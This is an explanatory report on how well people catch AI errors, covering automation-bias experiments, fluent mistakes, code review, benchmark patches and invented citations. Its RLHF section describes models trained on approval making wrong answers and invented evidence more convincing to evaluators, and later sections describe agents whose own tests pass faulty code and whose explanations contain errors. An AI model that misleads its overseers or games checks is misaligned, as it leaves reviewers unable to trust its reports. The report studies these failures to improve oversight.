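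In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not, as a draft reply does for the clerk. With no money at stake, people who didn't see the advice declined 35% of the questions, and people who saw it declined 1%.

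The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. Since correct answers became less common, some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid people ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. When they reminded people of this before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. AI didn't weaken the effect of money on declining, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. People without AI also declined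 more when they had money to lose, 41% of the time instead of 32%, so the gap between the groups hardly changed.

Following such bad advice may have been sensible delegation, although the paper argues that it can't be. Whether delegating is sensible depends on what people could have known at the time, and these participants had little reason to suspect that the model would fail on exactly these questions. In the experiments without payment, they were also no worse off giving a wrong answer than leaving a blank. With payment, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer more likely right than wrong, and most people would probably have thought that of a chatbot answering a film question. The experiments show convincingly that people don't notice when they reach a subject on which the model is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that people defer to AI against their better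 judgement.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

People who enjoy demanding thought were less likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's pooled data, and people who were paid and got feedback rejected more of them. Both results fit the idea that people defer to save effort. Time pressure should then have made people defer more, but in the second study a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). Time pressure had a clearer effect on the answers people gave when they rejected the advice. In the pooled analysis, people in a hurry were less likely to correct a wrong answer and more likely to replace it with another wrong one.

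In the first study, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to adopt its wrong answers, with the odds about three and a half times higher for each standard deviation of trust. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with advice from other people, which normally moves someone only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view. The comparison is suggestive, but their participants mostly knew little about the films, and none of them received the same wrong answers from a person. It is therefore hard to tell whether they deferred because the answers came from AI or would have accepted them from any source.

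There is less evidence for shared responsibility as an explanation. In the 1998 cockpit study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Skitka and colleagues later found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. But accountability also makes people try harder, so these results support the effort explanation too. People solving puzzles in a laboratory readily followed wrong advice even though they had nobody to share the blame with. Shared responsibility therefore isn't necessary for the effect, but it may add to it in workplaces that accept "the system recommended it" as an excuse.

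Effort and authority probably work together, since people spend less effort checking what they expect to be right. The behavior of the students with the gauges is the hardest to explain this way, because they often didn't look at the gauges even though they knew the readings were perfectly reliable and took only a glance to check.

### How far the planted errors mislead

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw far more errors than a good model would make. The mammogram software failed on half the cancers in the test set. Radiologists saw wrong scores on 12 of 40 mammograms, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in three of six cases, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film model was almost always wrong.

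Researchers do this because studying rare errors takes many cases. The 44 physicians made 264 diagnoses between them, and a model that was wrong 2% of the time would have given bad advice on about five. But the choice affects the total harm from relying on AI differently from the chance that someone follows a wrong answer when they meet one.

The experiments overstate the total harm. Planted errors in half of the cases lowered the physicians' average score by 11.6 points. If each error were equally harmful but errors appeared in only 5% of cases, the average would fall by just over one point.

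They also make it easy to overlook how much people gained from deferring when the advice was right. Shaw and Nave's first study allows a rough calculation. If the chatbot is wrong on a share p of puzzles, people with access to it should solve

71.0(1 − p) + 31.5p per cent

of them. This comes to about 67% when p is 10%, and to 51% when p is 50%, as it roughly was in the study. People working alone solved 45.8%. The chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before access to it made people worse on average.

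The calculation assumes that people would treat the advice the same way at every error rate, which is unlikely. People who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, so they may well follow a good model's wrong answers more often than they followed the chatbot's. The experiments could therefore make people look more careful than they would be at work. They could also make people look less careful, because the puzzles came with especially tempting wrong answers, whereas some of a model's real mistakes are obvious. The studies don't show which effect is larger. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

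For a firm that employs a checker, average performance matters less than how the checker handles errors. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they consulted and 7.3% of the right ones. At those rates, if 20 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker would stop about four of them and reject about 72 correct ones. Adding a person therefore doesn't guarantee better results than the AI alone, though a trained clerk may do much better than these participants, who were solving puzzles and not checking someone else's work.

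Most participants in the experiments also used an unfamiliar system for only one session and had little to lose from a mistake. Someone who works with the same model for a year may learn which claims it misreads, or may get used to agreeing with it.

Evidence from ordinary medical work is less alarming but still concerning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart recordings that a machine had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Researchers hadn't planted these errors. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to patients being given drugs they didn't need. Clinicians accepted errors far less often than people did in the puzzle studies, perhaps because they could read the recording themselves and knew the patient.

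*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The results do count against wholesale copying of anything the doctors wouldn't have written themselves. But if the chatbot's assessments were usually close to the doctors' own, copying would be hard to detect, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss it in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

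## Why well-written mistakes are hard to see

A checker can read every word, distrust the model and still approve a mistake. A draft might tell a customer that the shop takes back electrical goods only within 14 days, when the real limit is 30. That sentence reads just like the correct ones around it, so the refund clerk checking the draft has no particular reason to look up the limit.

### What fluency takes away

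A new employee who didn't know the returns policy would probably have written a worse reply, which might have been vague about dates or contradicted itself. Supervisors learn to treat these as warning signs, because people who don't understand a rule usually can't explain it well. A language model writes equally good English whether or not the rule exists, so the clerk can infer much less about the quality of the content from how well it is written.

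In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that even a model's faulty code looks plausibly correct, because the model builds it from the most probable next pieces of text. When a programmer makes a mistake, such as forgetting a step or misreading an ambiguous request, an experienced reviewer can often find it by thinking about the problem differently. Spinellis adds that writing code by hand used to test a programmer's understanding, since someone who didn't understand a system couldn't get far in changing it. A reviewer can approve a generated change without passing any such test, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

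The essay contains no measurements, and it slightly understates how often human programmers write tidy code with serious faults. But its argument holds as long as clumsiness is a better clue to error in human work than in a model's.

Fluent writing may also reassure people. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process. Naito also points out that someone reading a thermometer knows that the number is a temperature and what to compare it with, whereas someone reading generated text must first work out what kind of statement each sentence makes. A model can write "Your parcel arrived on 3 March" and "The crack suggests that the kettle was dropped" in the same even tone, but the reader has to check the first against the order record and use their judgement about kettles to assess the second.

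In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied people evaluating answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. The study is mainly qualitative, so it is better evidence of how people miss such errors than of how often they do.

### What training on approval leaves behind

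Developers commonly train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain how training on human ratings could affect which errors remain. When a rater notices a mistake, the answer scores badly, and training makes similar answers rarer. When the rater misses it, the wrong answer scores as well as a right one, so training doesn't discourage it. The remaining errors therefore resemble those that people overlook. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the same logic applies to refund replies.

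How much this harms users depends on what happens to the errors that raters notice. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies are wrong and a clerk would notice six of them, so four reach customers. If training turns the six noticeable errors into correct replies, four still reach customers. Customers are no worse off, although the clerk's checking no longer catches anything. But the model could instead learn to make those six errors convincing without correcting them. Then all ten reach customers, and raters still give higher scores.

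*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which the second outcome seemed to occur. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. After training on approximations of human approval, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted between 6 and 14 percentage points more of their outputs. On one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

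The evaluators worked as hard after the model was trained as they had before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

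This evidence is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment also had a visible weakness from the start, because it rewarded models for passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, but a developer who used it would be asking only for programs that pass simple tests.

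The argument therefore remains plausible, but this experiment can't show how large the effect is in the models people use. Bowkis and colleagues consider many current errors relatively easy to catch and worry more about harder work in future. They also expect "alien mistakes", which reviewers miss because no person would make them. For example, an AI doing research might save a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test", so the model can see from the name that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues' mistakes may not think to check the file name.

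### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

The clearest warning a model can give is the answer "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates AI models, pointed out when it launched its AA-Omniscience test that ordinary knowledge tests discourage this answer. If a right answer earns a mark and a wrong one carries no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports the share of questions not answered correctly where the model guessed wrongly instead of declining.

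In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, by this measure, GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor.

Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 92% of the rest, it gives about 32 wrong answers, or about a third of all the answers it offers. If that rate drops to 51%, it gives about 18 wrong answers, or roughly one in five. The checker then has fewer errors to find, and the model responds to the other 17 questions with "I don't know".

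But a low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful. On a results page from early September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines to answer almost everything. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the figures don't show how often a refund model would invent a returns rule.

### Telling ability from strictness

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone can recognise an error, because a clerk who rejects every reply catches every mistake. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a checker's ability to distinguish between correct and incorrect replies from their willingness to reject.

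The theory assumes that each output gives the checker some sense that it might be wrong. Wrong outputs produce a stronger sense on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct replies look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The checker rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion. Where they set that level is a matter of strictness. Their ability is the distance between the two groups' averages, which psychologists call d′ (pronounced "d-prime", and different from the catch rate d). If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

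d′ = z(d) − z(f),

where d is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the checker can't tell right from wrong at all. At a d′ of 2, a checker who is equally ready to accept and to reject gets 84% of cases right.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

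The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. This gives

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13.

The assumption of equal spread fits reasonably well here. It predicts that experts would agree less with a planted error than with a correct score about 79% of the time, and in the measurements they did so 77% of the time.

If the experts kept the same ability but became stricter, the formula predicts the following results.

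| Errors caught | Correct scores rejected |
|---|---|
| 44% (as measured) | 10% (as measured) |
| 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 56% |

Telling checkers to be tougher only moves them down this table. To catch more errors without rejecting more good work, they need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as the redesigns in the section on what helps people catch errors.

The experts caught larger errors more often. They disagreed with 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Scores ran from 1 to 5, so a four-point error meant giving the worst score instead of the best or the reverse, and the experts still let nearly half of these pass. They had already watched the video and scored it themselves, so they were better prepared than most checkers. However, their own scores often differed from one another's, so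 some apparent misses may have been differences of opinion.

Noticing an error seldom led the experts to change their own score. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues call this detection without revision, but an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to leave their own score alone. Of the scores they revised where the AI's score was a planted error, only 17% moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. Committing to a judgement beforehand seems to have protected them, whereas the refund clerk starts from the model's draft and has no earlier answer to keep.

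The formula also helps to compare checkers who differ in strictness. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code of what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain language did not help overall. Treating these figures as a 49% catch rate and a 26% false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.62. The people who solved puzzles with Shaw and Nave's chatbot rejected only 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, which also gives a d′ of about 0.62. On this rough comparison, the programmers caught more errors because they were more willing to reject what they were shown, and were no better at telling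 right from wrong.

### Why careful programmers missed silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed checkers step by step to find where they lose track of an error. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks.

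The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task, they rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it, both out of five. The researchers also logged participants' actions and recorded their gaze and heart rate.

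Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They gave a high confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%). Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

They hadn't simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
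|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. They missed the most defects early on, when they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

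One task shows why extensive checking achieved little. The agent had to write code that added up a gym member's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $20 charge followed by a $20 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would give $20. A test can reveal a defect only if the defect would change the test's result. Participants became confident as they saw test after test pass, although many of those tests would have passed whether or not the code was faulty.

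Some participants also asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well build the same misunderstanding into its test, so the faulty code passes.

More skilled participants fixed more defects, but less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, but they fixed only 8% of defects in a task about overlapping gym classes, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was 4.5 on the refund task and 4.1 on the gym class task.

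The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart rate didn't reliably indicate success, but people tended to rate themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they caught the defect.

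Halfway through, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised the defect more often, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap. An obvious failure may have had a similar but briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last group had only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

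The 39% figure doesn't carry over directly to professional work. The tasks were short, most participants were intermediate programmers, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would.

### When every test passes and the output is wrong

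Automatic tests can miss the same kind of error for months in a working system. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), Wei Wu studied a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send summaries to a messaging app. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically test individual pieces of code, and 827 other checks.

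Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic indicators stayed green. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Unit tests found almost none of them. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70%, by noticing, for example, that a summary looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

In four of the incidents, the system presented invented content as fact. One began with a malformed character in text the assistant had collected. The character broke a request to a language model, which returned an error message. A badly placed logging command saved that message where the news for the next model should have been. That model, asked to find themes, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine summary. Wu calls this "fail-plausible".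 An ordinary program would probably have produced an error or an empty page, and either would have looked wrong.

Wu counted only failures that had escaped automatic detection, so the tests were bound to do badly in a comparison with the reader. The count also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the 70% is not the share of failures that the reader catches. The figure comes from one system, with an operator whom Wu describes as unusually attentive. Most of the incidents also involved missing or degraded output, which is easier to spot than a well-written fabrication.

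Even so, the reader had an idea of what the assistant should have sent that day, which the tests lacked. Tests check for problems that someone has already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 from recurring. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks do.

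### Invented references that passed peer review

References in scientific papers are one of the few places where plausible errors can be counted outside an experiment, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the reference lists of accepted papers at four leading conferences in AI and computer security. They counted a reference only if the cited work doesn't seem to exist or the listed authors are substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. About one in twenty papers at two of the 2025 conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were likely invented. Some award-winning papers had them too.

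*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. An invented reference can have familiar authors, a sensible title and even a working link, so it passes a quick check.

In a survey of 97 researchers, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 76.7% of reviewers don't check references thoroughly. The invented references therefore show what gets through when reviewers focus on the argument and trust the reference list, which was reasonable when few authors would have invented a source. They are weak evidence of how well experts can detect a plausible error when they try.

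Peer review may still stop some of these papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found suspect references in a larger share of submitted papers than of accepted papers at language-processing conferences. But reviewers may have rejected those papers for other weaknesses without noticing the references.

Invented references are less common in some fields, and careless counting can exaggerate the problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education research and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference in 2026, 2.3% of papers had at least one.

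Russinovich and colleagues used software to audit the citations at one conference for about four cents a paper. Their tool can confirm that a cited work exists and that the citation names the right authors, but a reviewer still has to read both the work and the sentence citing it to tell whether it supports the claim.

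## Subtle errors in generated code

A code change from an AI agent usually goes through several checks on its way to a live system. The agent runs tests, often ones it wrote itself. When it opens a pull request, the project's own tests run automatically. A programmer then reviews and merges the change, and the company releases it, ideally to a few machines first so that a fault affects only some users. Mistakes can get through at each of these points.

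### How a wrong patch passes

Most of the evidence about tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The benchmark runs the project's tests on the edited code, including those the human developer added with the original fix. If they pass, the problem counts as solved.

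The developer wrote those tests to confirm one fix and had no reason to anticipate every other attempted fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call any patch that passes the tests "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many plausible patches fail stricter tests. A language model first wrote extra tests for each problem, partly to cover lines of code that the earlier tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the official fix that still passed the benchmark's tests, and wrote more tests to catch them.

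The faulty versions were much more useful than the extra coverage. Running more lines raised from 190 to 198 the number of problems on which at least one accepted patch now failed. Adding tests based on the faulty versions raised it to 251. A test can run a line of code without checking whether the result is right, so a project's tests can run nearly all of its code and still miss many errors.

The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the results for all 39 agents in the released data and got 18.6% (2,682 of 14,446). The patches date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but the original tests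 would still miss the ones they make.

Harder problems don't necessarily come with better tests. Strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and in 35 the patch fixed only part of the problem. One of the logic errors was in a patch for Django, a framework for building websites. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. The button appeared only for users with permission to change records, and the agent's task was to show it to users with permission to add them instead. The agent's code required both permissions. Most users who try the button will have both and notice nothing, but someone who is allowed only to add records will find the button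 missing and see no error message.

### One bug, line by line

Another Django task shows how small the difference between a right and a wrong patch can be. Django can start the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database system, and has to give that program the database password. The task was to pass the password through an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program sets for another to read. The first three lines below are the essential part of one leading agent's patch, and the fourth shows how Django then uses them.

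```python
1  env = os.environ.copy()
2  if passwd:
3      env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
4  subprocess.run(args, env=env)
```

Line 1 copies the existing environment variables. Line 2 checks that there is a password, and line 3 stores it under the name that PostgreSQL looks for. Line 4 starts the PostgreSQL program with those variables.

The official fix differs only in line 3, which is `env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`. The `str()` converts the password to text, because an environment variable can only hold text. If a programmer has written the password in quotation marks, as `'secret'`, Python already treats it as text and the conversion changes nothing. If the password is `123456` without quotation marks, Python treats it as a number. The official version converts that number to text, but the agent's version doesn't, so line 4 fails with an error.

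The original test supplied `'secret'` as the password and checked that `'secret'` came out. Both versions pass that test, as did 25 patches with the same omission. Those 25 patches failed when the strengthened test supplied a number instead. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have had to consider passwords that aren't text, and nothing in the patch's four lines suggests that case.

It is debatable whether this is an error. The task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, didn't mention numeric passwords, and a programmer who leaves out the quotation marks could fairly be blamed. The failure is also obvious and easy to fix. The missing "Save as new" button is arguably worse, because the task said which permission should control it and the people affected may never find out why they can't see it.

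### How many rejected patches are really wrong

This doubt also applies to the overall figures, because a strict test can reject a good patch. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems and found 53 where their new tests checked for details of the official fix that the problem didn't require. In one case, the official fix limited some displayed text to 42 characters, so a new test rejected any patch that displayed more. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out all the new tests for those 53 problems would lower the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

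The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate a specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. The benchmark therefore fails some good patches as well as passing bad ones.

In a study of AI reviewers, Shen and colleagues checked the labels on 90 Django patches against written rules. The strengthened tests had rejected 60 of the patches and accepted 30. The researchers judged eight of the rejected patches correct and three of the accepted ones wrong, bringing the total of wrong patches to 55. A language model then classified 32 of those 55 as cases where the problem description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checked.

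By that judgement, at most 23 of the 60 rejected patches clearly failed to do what the description asked. The strengthened tests rejected 16.7% of all passing Django patches, so the share that were clearly wrong might be about

16.7% × 23/60 ≈ 6%.

This estimate is rough because it relies on a model's judgement and a small sample, with at most one rejected patch per problem. It may also be too lenient, because programmers expect many things that nobody writes down, such as not breaking a feature next to the one they asked about. But it suggests that the 19% figure combines clear failures with many arguable ones.

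People often can't settle the arguable cases either. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe PatchDiff, an audit that ran patched programs and the officially fixed versions on the same inputs and looked for differences. It flagged 260 of 877 plausible patches. Researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. In an earlier study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 automatically generated patches, with five judgements on each. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches. To judge the other 71, a checker might have to ask whoever wanted the change what they meant.

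Some errors are much easier to catch. In the PatchDiff audit, 68 of the 877 patches failed tests that the project's developers had already written but the benchmark hadn't run. A company can find such errors by running its full set of tests before each merge. A reported pass also depends on the software that reads the test results. Another audit found faults in such software, and correcting them changed the results for 79 patches from SWE-bench Verified.

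### When the agent writes the tests

Outside benchmarks, a new request often has no existing test, so the agent writes one, and that test may reflect the same misunderstandings as the agent's code. In an experiment by Wu, Feng and colleagues, two models wrote patches for 449 problems, and the patches had to pass tests generated by another AI system. Of the patches that passed, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed tests that the models had not seen.

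The researchers then let the models revise their patches in response to the generated tests, as coding agents normally do.

| Model and stage | Passed generated tests | Also passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

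Revision produced a few more good patches from each model, but it produced even more that passed the generated tests and failed the hidden ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches passing the generated tests rose by 22, but 14 of that increase failed the hidden tests. A company that merged only the patches that passed its tests would have gained eight good changes and 14 bad ones. Both models are old, and a stronger model may write better tests. The experiment still shows why a test that an agent has used to improve its code is weaker evidence than one it has never seen.

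People also write code that passes the tests they have but fails others. An earlier experiment found this problem in patches by novice programmers. But an agent can try many patches quickly, so it has more chances to find one that passes an incomplete test.

### What kinds of defect appear

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, December 2025) was extended in November 2026 to cover 126 studies published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs appear in 59% and include crashes, slow performance, and code that works but is hard to read or maintain. Syntax errors, which stop a program from running, appear in 48%.

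These percentages are shares of studies, so they don't mean that 83% of generated programs have functional bugs. A study that found one bug in a thousand programs would count the same as one that found hundreds. The research also lags behind current models. Models in the GPT family appear in 85% of the studies, many of them versions that developers have since replaced, and Claude models appear in fewer than 10%. Gao and colleagues left out studies that focus mainly on security, so the survey provides little information about vulnerabilities.

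The survey cites a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to fix. They found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual situations such as an empty list) the hardest to diagnose. Python code with a missing bracket won't run, but code that fails to subtract refunds from a total, as the programmer wanted, can run without an error.

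Tests can contain bugs too, although only 9% of the studies report any. A faulty test may raise a false alarm, which wastes time but at least attracts attention. It may also pass when the code is wrong, and then people trust the code more than they would without the test.

### Errors that never reach the commit history

Most studies examine finished code, so they miss the mistakes an agent makes and fixes while writing it. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) looked for these mistakes in the full record of a project to build a program that works out the data formats Apple's software uses. Claude models wrote everything, including 21,000 lines of program code and about as much test code. Leith searched the session transcripts for tests that failed and then passed after an edit. A language model sorted these episodes by cause, and a person checked every one it classed as a defect.

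Leith found such errors on 15 of the 105 occasions (14.3%) when the agent generated code. The agent fixed all of them before committing the code to the project's permanent history. In eight cases the mistake was in a new test, and in three the agent had changed the code correctly but not updated an existing test. The other four (3.8% of all the occasions) were errors in the program itself.

The 14.3% includes only errors that the tests caught, not those that got through. If the code and its test shared an error, the test would have passed first time and Leith would have counted that occasion as clean. Some of the record was also missing. The project had a single user, so other projects could have quite different rates.

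Leith also compared the reasons for the project's commits with those in human projects. Between 10% and 14% of the project's commits were made in response to a problem, whereas the median for 7,557 projects on GitHub was 20%. The lower share might mean that the agent made fewer mistakes, or that nobody had found some of its mistakes yet.

Reviewers often ask an agent to explain its work, and Leith checked how reliable the answers were. About one reply in four or five contained a factual error. The agent's claims were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. A reviewer can therefore rely more on the agent's answer about which tests ran than on its answer about whether a proposed fix will work.

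### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, judge more than whether a change works. They may reject one that duplicates existing code or that nobody will be able to understand in a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced developers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions.

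METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark, even after adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

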